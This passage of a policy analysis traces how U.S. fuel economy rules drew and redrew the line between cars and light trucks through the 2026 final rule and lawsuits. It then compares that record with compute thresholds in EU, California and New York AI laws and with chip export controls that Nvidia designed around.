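States, cities and environmental groups challenged the 2006 rule in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court decided *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* in November 2007 and reissued its opinion with changes in August 2008. It faulted NHTSA for putting no dollar value on the carbon dioxide emissions that a stricter standard would prevent, and for leaving heavy pickups and vans outside the standards. It also faulted the agency for keeping the old categories despite evidence that manufacturers built SUVs, vans and pickups mainly to carry people and that owners seldom drove them off-road.

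In a case of this kind, judges decide whether the agency explained its decision adequately, not whether it made the best choice. The court therefore left the definitions to NHTSA, telling it to revise them or give a valid reason for keeping them. The second option gave the agency considerable discretion.

Congress changed the law between the two versions of the opinion. The Energy Independence and Security Act of December 2007 required size-based standards for cars as well as trucks, which removed the old obstacle to reclassifying SUVs as cars. It also told NHTSA to write separate standards for "work trucks", which dealt with the heavy pickups (Federal Register, 2025). The Act did not change the line between cars and light trucks. This is weak evidence that Congress approved of the old tests, even though a court had criticised them a month earlier, because a large energy bill leaves many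 things alone for no particular reason.

### Two-wheel-drive SUVs in 2009

NHTSA's main response came in March 2009, when it decided that each version of an SUV had to qualify as a truck by itself. Some manufacturers had classed the two-wheel-drive version as a truck because the four-wheel-drive version passed the off-highway test. From model year 2011, a two-wheel-drive SUV with two rows of seats and a GVWR of 6,000 pounds or less was a passenger car.

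The usual estimate is that about 1.4 million vehicles a year were reclassified as cars. That must have been a projection, because the rule came out before manufacturers had built any model year 2011 vehicles. EPA's later data suggest that the actual number was probably a little over a million, in a market that had not recovered from the recession. SUVs classed as cars made up 10.0 per cent of about 12 million vehicles in model year 2011, or 1.2 million, and a few of those would have been cars under the old reading too.

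This was the largest change to the dividing line between cars and light trucks before 2026, and it left all-wheel-drive crossovers classified as trucks. Almost all later growth in SUVs was in vehicles classified as trucks.

### Waiting and watching

In 2010 and 2012 NHTSA and EPA issued joint rules that set standards into the 2020s. Both times NHTSA kept the truck tests and chose to watch how the market developed.

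Waiting to change the definition was reasonable in 2010. Manufacturers had only just adjusted to the reclassification of two-wheel-drive SUVs, and the new footprint curves were supposed to reduce the benefit of classifying a vehicle as a truck. For a small crossover, the curves cut that benefit by more than half, measured in fuel. Reclassifying more vehicles would also have required NHTSA to refit both curves, since it bases them on the fuel economy of the vehicles in each category.

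By the end of the decade, light trucks made up more than half of production. NHTSA revised the standards in 2020, 2022 and 2024 but kept the classification tests each time. It had promised to monitor the problem without saying what would make it act, so the promise committed it to little.

### Who gained from the delay

Ford, General Motors and Chrysler gained the most at first, and the 2012 rules favoured them again. EPA's standards for model years 2017 to 2021 required improvements of about 5 per cent a year from cars and 3.5 per cent from light trucks. Volkswagen, which sold few trucks in the United States, refused to endorse the plan and complained that it put an unfair burden on cars.

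Over time, more companies had a reason to keep the old tests. By the 2020s Toyota and Honda, which had gained nothing from the truck label in the 1990s, were selling large numbers of all-wheel-drive crossovers that counted as trucks, and Mazda sold little else. A change that would have hurt mainly three companies in 1990 would have hurt most of the industry by 2024. Those who would have benefited from a change, such as pedestrians and drivers of small cars, would each have gained only a little and were much harder to organise.

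Automakers' investment in crossovers also raised the cost of changing the definition. Suppose a company sells 300,000 crossovers a year, each with a footprint of 45 square feet and a rating of 29 mpg. On the model year 2012 curves, they beat the truck target of 28.3 mpg but miss the car target of 33.4 mpg by 4.4 mpg. If NHTSA had moved them into the car fleet, the company would have owed about $240 a vehicle at the penalty rate then in force, or $73 million a year, unless it had efficient cars or credits to make up the difference.

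If the company had known about the change before it designed the crossover, it might have chosen a smaller engine or a hybrid system at modest cost. Once it has tooled a factory and signed engine contracts, it has to pay for the same improvement on top of what it has already spent. This is a fair argument for giving companies several years' notice, but a poor one for never changing the rule. Companies launch new models every year, so a delay with no set end date would leave them just as unprepared.

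### The tests proposed in December 2025

In its proposal, NHTSA wrote that the classification system "no longer lives up to its anticipated use". It planned to return to what it saw as the purpose of the 1975 Act by putting vehicles for moving people in one fleet and vehicles for hauling cargo or driving off-road in the other. The new tests would start in model year 2028.

| Route to the truck label | Tests through MY 2027 | Proposed from MY 2028 |
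|---|---|---|
| Clearance, with four-wheel drive or a GVWR over 6,000 pounds | Any four of five measures | All four measures that remain after dropping axle clearance |
| Folding third row | Qualifies by itself | Removed |
| Payload and towing | No such test | A new score, the Light-Duty Work Factor |

The minimums for the four remaining clearance measures would stay the same, according to S&P Global. The proposal would drop axle clearance, which modern crossovers passed almost automatically, and require a vehicle to meet all the other measures instead of letting it fail one. Nearly every vehicle that NHTSA found one measure short in model year 2024 had failed on approach angle, so a truck would need a high or short nose to qualify by clearance. The Kia Seltos with all-wheel drive, which meets the approach angle but sits too low, would be classified as a car.

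NHTSA's description of the fleet supports a rough estimate that the new tests would reclassify somewhere between a third and a half of new vehicles, compared with roughly a tenth in model year 2011. NHTSA called most of the 68 per cent classed as trucks unfit for off-road use and of little value for cargo. If only those trucks changed category, they would account for more than 34 in every 100 new vehicles. If pickups stay trucks, the most that could change is about 52 in every 100, the combined share of minivans, vans and SUVs classed as trucks in model year 2024. The actual number would be lower, because the Jeep Wrangler and other serious off-roaders would remain trucks, as would SUVs that can tow and carry enough.

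The truck share would then fall to between about 15 and 30 per cent without any change in what people drive. EPA applies current definitions to every past model year, so if it adopts the new ones, much of the rise in the truck share since 1975 will disappear from its tables.

### Why both averages would fall

Moving crossovers into the car fleet lowers the average fuel economy of both fleets, whereas relabelling a car as a truck raised both. In EPA's real-world figures for model year 2024, vehicles classed as cars average 35.1 mpg and light trucks 24.4. If 35 of every 100 new vehicles moved from trucks to cars and averaged 27 mpg, they would be less efficient than the cars they joined and more efficient than the pickups and large SUVs they left. The car average would fall to 30.5 mpg and the truck average to 22.0, while the average for the whole fleet would stay at 27.2.

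NHTSA proposed to refit the car and truck curves to the reclassified fleets. A car curve fitted partly to crossovers sets lower targets for sedans than one fitted to sedans alone, and a truck curve fitted without crossovers sets lower targets for pickups. So reclassification does not save fuel by itself. The agency could have combined it with a demanding car curve, which would have pushed crossovers towards the fuel economy of sedans, but it chose curves that existing gasoline vehicles could largely meet.

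Under the change, a wagon and a crossover with the same footprint would have the same target, and the wagon would usually meet it more easily because it is lower. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said station wagons might come back, according to Axios' *The (possible) return of the Woody station wagon* (2025). He was right that the old rule had discouraged them, but Americans have spent two generations getting used to sitting higher, and few carmakers still sell wagons.

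### What the new tests reward

To keep a crossover in the truck fleet, a company could redesign the vehicle's front end. In the earlier example, increasing the approach angle from 20 to 28 degrees would mean raising the bumper by about 12 centimetres or moving it back by about 22. Most crossovers have no room to move the bumper back, because the engine is there.

Raising the nose increases fuel use on the highway, and if the bonnet rises with it, the vehicle also becomes more dangerous to pedestrians. The Autopian, a car enthusiasts' website, already blames the clearance tests for the awkward chins on many crossovers. The stricter test would probably affect the design of fewer vehicles, because so many fall far short of 28 degrees, but it would affect those designs more strongly. A minivan with all-wheel drive could also qualify if its maker raised it far enough, though few families would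 probably want one.

The payload and towing score gives companies a cheaper way in. NHTSA already uses a work factor for heavier pickups and vans, where the formula is

work factor = 0.75 × (payload + 500 pounds if the vehicle has four-wheel drive) + 0.25 × towing capacity

An all-wheel-drive crossover that can carry 1,550 pounds and tow 5,000 scores about 2,790 on this formula. A four-wheel-drive pickup that can carry 2,000 pounds and tow 10,000 scores 4,375. The gap is wide enough that a sensibly placed threshold would separate most crossovers from most pickups. This fits S&P Global's view that towing and payload would not keep models like the Ford Explorer in the truck fleet.

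Manufacturers are more likely to respond by changing large SUVs that fall between those two scores. Both inputs are ratings the manufacturer declares. It can raise them with stiffer springs, a larger radiator and a stronger hitch, and on some models it may only need to rate the vehicle less conservatively. Raising the towing rating by 1,000 pounds adds 250 points on the heavy-truck formula, even if no owner tows a trailer.

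NHTSA assumed that trucks under the new tests "will exhibit true non-passenger capabilities". A vehicle with a high score can pull a heavy load, but the score is weak evidence of what the vehicle is for. The agency made much the same assumption about removable seats in 1977. The new score is still a better test than the old one, because towing capacity is harder to fake than a folding seat and more closely related to work. But companies set their own towing ratings and have to clear only a single threshold, so a likely result is a group of family SUVs rated just above it.

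### The final rule

NHTSA signed the final rule on 25 September 2026, released it three days later and published it on 30 September as document 2026-19964. It took effect at the end of November. NHTSA's summary lists vehicle classification among the parts of the programme it amended but does not describe the new tests. *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule* (Cuccio, 2026) reports that the rule changes the criteria for a light truck and will reclassify some of today's trucks as cars.

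Model year 2028 vehicles will start to go on sale in 2027, so companies have had little time to redesign them. Many crossovers now classified as trucks will become cars in their first year under the new rule. Any changes to their front ends or towing ratings will come when the models are next due for replacement.

### Why the label is worth little for now

The new definition decides which of two standards a vehicle falls under, but automakers currently pay no penalty for missing either one. Before the penalty was reset to zero in July 2025, moving a company's crossovers into its car fleet could have cost it tens of millions of dollars a year. Now the move would bring only paperwork and perhaps some embarrassment.

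The standards themselves are also much lower. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, compared the fleet averages that successive rules would have required.

| Rule | MY 2026 (mpg) | MY 2031 (mpg) |
|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | 40.4 | Not covered |
| Biden administration | 49.1 | 50.4 |
| Proposal of December 2025 | 30.4 | 34.5 |

The final rule raised the 2031 figure slightly, to about 34.9 mpg. Much of the drop from 50.4 mpg comes from NHTSA's new position that the law forbids it to count electric vehicles or credits when it decides what level is feasible. The agency says the Biden administration's rules violated this restriction.

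Accounts differ on whether 34.9 mpg requires any improvement. Roll Call calls it a modest increase from about 30.1 mpg in 2024, whereas the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026) says the 2031 fleet could be less efficient than the 2024 fleet. The 30.1 figure is probably the amended requirement for 2024 rather than what vehicles achieved, since the proposal had 30.4 mpg for 2026 and increases of 0.5 per cent a year before that. EPA's real-world average of 27.2 mpg for model year 2024 corresponds to roughly 34 to 39 mpg on the CAFE scale, so the Center's reading is more plausible, although the 2024 average includes electric vehicles, which the new standard leaves out.

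EPA's repeal of its greenhouse gas standards removed a second reason for manufacturers to want crossovers classified as trucks. EPA had used NHTSA's definitions, so a crossover that counted as a truck got an easier target under both programmes. The greenhouse gas standards were harder to ignore because manufacturers need EPA's certificate to sell a vehicle, whereas under CAFE they could pay a fee for each tenth of a mile per gallon they fell short. The greenhouse gas standards therefore preserved some of the benefit of truck classification after Congress abolished the CAFE penalty.

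On 12 February 2026, EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, along with the light, medium and heavy vehicle standards based on it, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. The repeal also ended a separate attempt to limit the reward for size. In its standards for model year 2027 onwards, EPA had tried to stop companies from exploiting the old loopholes, according to The New Republic's *The Truck-Size Loophole in the EPA’s Car Emissions Rule*. Under those standards, Ford's heaviest pickups could still emit more than three times as much carbon dioxide as an F-150.

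The reclassification will not affect buyers through the gas guzzler tax either. Congress tied that tax's exemption for trucks to the rules in force in 1978, so a crossover reclassified as a car under the CAFE programme can still count as a truck for the tax.

If a later Congress restored the penalty and a later NHTSA raised the standards, crossovers would have to meet those standards as cars, and the new line between cars and light trucks would matter far more than it does now. Companies that expect this have some reason to plan for it, but Roll Call notes that the lower starting point will make it harder for a future administration to restore the earlier standards.

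### Reactions and lawsuits

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents domestic and foreign carmakers, told Roll Call that NHTSA "made the right call" with the direction of the rule. Its president, John Bozzella, objected to the earlier standards because they had in effect required a switch to electric vehicles. Carmakers had profited from the old categories for decades, but losing the truck label mattered little to them because they were getting lower standards and no penalties in return.

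The U.S. Department of Transportation's *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative* says the rule will cut the average cost of a new vehicle by $1,300 and save 1,900 lives by encouraging people to buy new cars. The Environmental Defense Fund responded by citing NHTSA's own analysis, which found that drivers would spend an average of $1,600 more on gasoline. By the government's numbers, the average buyer would therefore lose about $300 over the life of the vehicle, though the saving comes before the extra fuel bills. Both figures depend on forecasts. The saving assumes that manufacturers pass on lower costs, which experts quoted by the Associated Press doubt, and the fuel bill would be larger at the gasoline prices of late 2026.

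Oil prices had risen sharply because of the conflict with Iran over the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes, according to St. John (2026), in *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules*. The timing may matter in court because NHTSA has to weigh the country's need to conserve energy when it sets a standard, and in the proposal it had argued against giving that need too much weight. The agency expects the final rule to increase fuel use by 121 billion gallons through 2050, somewhat less than Americans burn in a year.

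The Center for Biological Diversity, the Sierra Club, the Environmental Defense Fund, the Conservation Law Foundation and Public Citizen sued together on 2 October 2026, and a coalition of 26 states, counties and cities sued the same day. The coalition argues that NHTSA's new reading of the law leaves the programme "toothless", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit challenging Trump Administration’s illegal rollback of fuel-economy* (2026). Michigan, the home of Ford and General Motors, joined the coalition, as The Alpena News' *Nessel joins lawsuit challenging Trump administration’s rollback of fuel economy standards* (2026) reports.

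The plaintiffs have publicly objected to the level of the standards, not to the line between cars and trucks. The Center for Biological Diversity won its 2007 case against NHTSA partly because the agency refused to move that line, and it is now asking a court to throw out the rule that moves it. If the judges strike down the whole rule, the old classification tests will return along with the old standards. The proposal had a section on severability, the doctrine that lets part of a rule survive when a court rejects the rest, so the new categories could in principle survive even if the court rejects the new standards.

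## Where do AI laws draw comparable lines?

Laws on advanced AI also put products into categories with different duties. Most sort them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York use 10^26.

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might sustain 40 per cent of that speed in training. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, that run would cost about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million.

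Legislators like to define thresholds by compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. More compute has also generally produced more capable models, though developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less compute.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces these duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models from attackers. Open-source models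 are exempt from the documentation duties unless they have systemic risk.

The EU AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Exceeding this compute threshold only shifts the burden of proof, whereas NHTSA's truck tests settled a vehicle's category.

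A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the category if the Commission is not convinced. The European Commission's *Article 52* also lets the Commission designate a model by its own decision. The criteria, listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data and the kinds of input and output. A small model can therefore end up in the stricter category, whereas NHTSA could not reclassify a crossover that met its tests just because families used it as a car.

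The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later it sent its first requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

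The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission can do so by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states block it. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 when the amended Act appeared in July.

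### How developers count the operations

The developer does the counting. One method is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Another starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to process the text and four to correct the model's errors. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, for a model that rivalled leading American ones when it came out in December 2024.

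In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts any method of estimating compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have exceeded the threshold. According to PPC Land, providers are also supposed to forecast their compute when they plan a model, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

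The guidelines set a lower line of 10^23 FLOP for counting as a general-purpose model. The model must also be able to produce language, or images or video from text. The FLOP line is only indicative, so a model can exceed it and still be too specialised to qualify.

Many companies modify somebody else's model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. A company that does this becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, one-third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $1.5 million at the prices above. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that cannot know the original figure uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects most fine-tuning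 to stay below the threshold.

A developer can also distil a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs. The smaller model may then be very capable even though its own training took little compute. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, such as those outputs, towards the smaller model's total.

### California and New York

California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that focusing on the largest models could give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which also uses the 10^26 threshold. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

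SB 53 calls a model above that line a frontier model. The compute count includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning. The statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), is meant to prevent catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. But a developer cannot get an exemption by showing that its model poses no such risk, and the state cannot apply the law to a dangerous model that used less compute.

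The second line is revenue. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), publish a transparency report for each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Only these large developers face civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A well-funded start-up with no sales could therefore train a very large model and have to do little more than publish transparency reports and report serious incidents.

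New York's RAISE Act originally covered models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the final version follows California's law on which models it covers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue-based one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

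### Federal law

No federal statute draws a comparable line. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

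In 2026, a bipartisan House draft on AI would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft that September combined pre-emption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That power would depend on a judgement about the model rather than a count of operations.

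| Line | What it measures | Who measures | What crossing it brings | Can the developer rebut it? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video | Developer | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Yes, the line is indicative | Commission, in its guidelines |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Developer | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Yes | Commission, by delegated act |
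| EU, modified model | More than a third of the original's compute | Company that modifies it | A provider's duties for the modification | Yes, the line is indicative | Commission, in its guidelines |
| EU, high-risk system (from December 2027) | Intended use | Provider | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight | Yes, for some minor tasks | Commission, for the list of uses |
| California, frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Developer | Transparency and incident reports | No | Legislature |
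| California, large developer | The same, and revenue above $500 million | Developer | Safety framework, penalties up to $1 million | No | Legislature |
| New York, large developer (from January 2027) | Compute and revenue, as in California | Developer | Similar duties, penalties up to $3 million for repeat violations | No | Legislature |

### Capability and intended use

The EU also regulates AI systems by what they are for. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed use, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or assessing creditworthiness. The Commission must review the list every year and can amend it (European Commission, 2025). A law passed in July 2026 postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*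 (2026).

This is close to what Congress wrote in 1975, when it defined a passenger automobile by what manufacturers built it primarily to do. NHTSA replaced that test with a list of physical features. The EU instead looks at the provider's statements about its product, including instructions and advertising. A provider can rule out a regulated use in its instructions, but a customer who still uses the system for that purpose takes on the provider's duties.

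Lines based directly on capability are harder to find. The EU's test for systemic risk uses capability in principle, but in practice it classifies models mostly by compute. California lets large developers choose their own thresholds for deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but requires them to set these out in a framework. Two companies can therefore put the same ability on different sides of the line and both comply.

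The compute lines resemble the truck tests most, because both use something easy to measure as a proxy for something harder to observe. Truck makers used ground clearance to show that a vehicle was for rough country, and AI laws use the number of training operations to indicate how dangerous a model is. Compute is probably the better indicator, because a developer that wants a much more capable model often has to use more of it, whereas few crossover buyers want to drive off-road. But the count leaves out the operations a model performs in use, and developers now make models considerably more capable by letting them reason for longer before they answer.

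### Chips made for export limits

The clearest AI example of designing to a threshold comes from export control. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used.

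Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its transfer rate is exactly 600. BIS had evidently chosen both thresholds to cover it. By November 2022 Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its transfer rate cut to 400. Nvidia said publicly that the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control". In March 2023 it did the same with the much faster H100, selling the Chinese version as the H800.

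| Chip | Transfer rate (gigabytes a second) | Processing score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Licence required from 2022 |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | Licence required from 2022 |
| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | Free until April 2025 |

A slower connection between chips matters when thousands of them train one model together, because they constantly share results. It matters much less when a few chips run a finished model. Engineers can also work around it, and DeepSeek described in detail how it reduced traffic between the 2,048 H800s it used to train V3.

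BIS replied in October 2023, a year after the first rule. It dropped the transfer rate from the test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence for any data-centre chip. To stop companies from selling several small chips in place of a large one, it added a limit on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It also created a lower tier, starting at a score of 2,400 or a density of 3.2. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping chips in this tier.

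Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Since the transfer rate no longer counted, Nvidia raised it back to 900. It also made a slightly slower version of its best gaming card for China, with a score of about 4,700 against the limit of 4,800. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

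It took her successors sixteen months, until April 2025, to require a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or transfer speeds. The 2023 test had measured neither. The H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, which suited it to running trained models. Three months later the administration let sales resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

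Since then the policy has loosened. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences case by case for more powerful chips, including the H200, whose score is nearly seven times the H20's. In July a US official described exports of the H200 to China as "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first licensed deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By then China's own import approvals were also limiting shipments.

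Chinese companies could also avoid the test without a new chip. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains that a company could rent time in another country on a processor it could not legally buy. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). It depends on who uses the chip, which a new design would not change.

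The chip rules resemble the truck tests even more closely than the compute thresholds do, because they classify products by design features that engineers can adjust one at a time. The A800 is comparable to the Subaru Outback, which Subaru adjusted to meet the clearance minimums.

### Models near the thresholds

By July 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted at least 201 models that reached the EU's 10^23 line and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack. Counts at 10^25 are less consistent. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Epoch AI, gives more than 30 models in early May 2026, up from about 12 in late April. Developers are very unlikely to have released 18 such models in a fortnight, and Epoch AI had already listed more than 30 in June 2025. The true number is probably much higher now, since Bertuzzi reported in April that tens more would cross the line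 within months.

Outsiders know least about which models cross California's line. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was among the first trained with more than 10^26 operations. Leading American developers seldom publish their training compute, and California does not require it in transparency reports, so any count of models above the line relies on estimates.

The same secrecy makes it very hard to tell whether developers stop just short of a threshold. Sallee and Slemrod could detect bunching under the gas guzzler tax because the government published each car's fuel economy to a tenth of a mile per gallon. Outside estimates of a model's compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so they may not distinguish a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP from one at 1.8 × 10^25. DeepSeek published enough to calculate V3's total, but it was too far below the EU line to suggest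 that DeepSeek was trying to stay just under it, and a shortage of chips is a simpler explanation.

The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Even a complete list would include only models above the line, so researchers looking for bunching would still need to know about those just below it.

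## What does the light-truck record predict for AI categories?

The light-truck record supports five predictions about how companies will respond to laws that sort AI models into categories. For each prediction, the table gives an observation that would support it and one that would count against it.

| Prediction | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Products near the line move first, through changes that barely affect the risk | More models or fine-tuning runs just under a line than just over it | As many just over it as just under |
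| The looser category grows most where customers already want its products | Models below the line gain share mainly in work that small models already do well | Customers switch to them for work that needs the strongest models |
| The response grows with the cost of complying and the strength of enforcement | More avoidance in the EU than in California, and more among makers of cheap systems than among frontier developers | Frontier developers give up a lot of ability to escape cheap duties |
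| Definitions persist once companies have invested in them | The EU's line and counting rules still stand in 2030, although studies show a poor fit | Officials tighten a definition within a year or two, over developers' objections |
| Each repair creates an incentive of its own | Products gather at the new line within a product generation or two | Companies leave the new line alone |

Writers on AI law have drawn similar lessons from other industries. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, collects cases in which a law relied on a proxy for what legislators cared about and the proxy failed. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a detailed law on digital tape recorders that left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. Within six years a court had ruled that an early MP3 player was exempt. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong,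 argues that companies have often evaded technical thresholds by placing products just below them, and predicts that they will do the same under AI rules. The fuel economy record adds half a century of data on prices, sales and designs, which gives some idea of how strongly companies might respond to AI categories.

### Small changes near the line

Manufacturers mostly changed vehicles that were already close to qualifying as light trucks. Subaru planned to raise the Outback sedan by an inch and a half, and the all-wheel-drive Kia Seltos has exactly the minimum required approach angle. In Japan, cars clustered at the weights where the fuel economy targets became easier. None of these changes made a vehicle much better at hauling or crossing rough ground.

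An AI developer can do even less than a carmaker, because it can change how it counts training operations without changing the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list operations that a law could include or leave out, such as those a developer repeats after a run fails and those it uses to generate synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on its final run, 1.5 × 10^25 on repeating failed stretches, and 10^25 on generating synthetic training text. The total is 8 × 10^25 if only the final run counts and 1.05 × 10^26 if all three count, so the same model could fall on either side of California's threshold.

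It therefore matters who writes the counting rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two public guides to counting compute and cost, one of them from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies. NHTSA similarly relied on industry in 1977, when Ford and International Harvester assured it that five clearance measures would separate off-road vehicles from the rest.

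### Where customers already want the looser category

The truck category grew fastest among vehicles that people wanted anyway. Buyers valued all-wheel drive, for example, at nearly three times the credit for converting a car to a truck.

Customers already choose smaller AI models for routine work such as sorting email, where price and speed matter more than ability. A compute threshold adds a little to that preference, but small models will probably become more common in such work even if the law has no effect. Researchers could look for the law's contribution by comparing the EU with countries that have no threshold, much as Australia provides a comparison for SUVs. That comparison would miss part of the effect, though, because developers sell the same models almost everywhere.

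The main reason to expect a smaller shift toward the looser category in AI than in cars is that companies generally find the most capable models, which they want for their hardest work, in the stricter category. Families who wanted the largest vehicles found them in the looser one.

### What compliance costs a developer

Toyota and Honda had no reason to seek the truck label in the 1990s because they gained nothing from it, while other companies adjusted cars to avoid a step of a few hundred dollars in the gas guzzler tax. How much AI developers respond to a category should likewise depend on what they save by staying below its threshold.

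The Future Society, a think tank that favoured strict rules, estimated in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) the cost of complying with the most demanding draft of the EU's duties then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months on San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. It also assumed that every tenfold increase in training compute would lengthen internal testing by a third. The last column of the table below compares its totals with the cost of renting chips for the final training run, at $2 an hour for each H100.

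| Training compute (FLOP) | Compliance cost | Share of total investment | Share of the final run's rental price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.82 million | 1.34% | About 60% |
| 10^25 | €0.98 million | 0.42% | About 8% |
| 10^26 | €1.41 million | 0.07% | About 1% |

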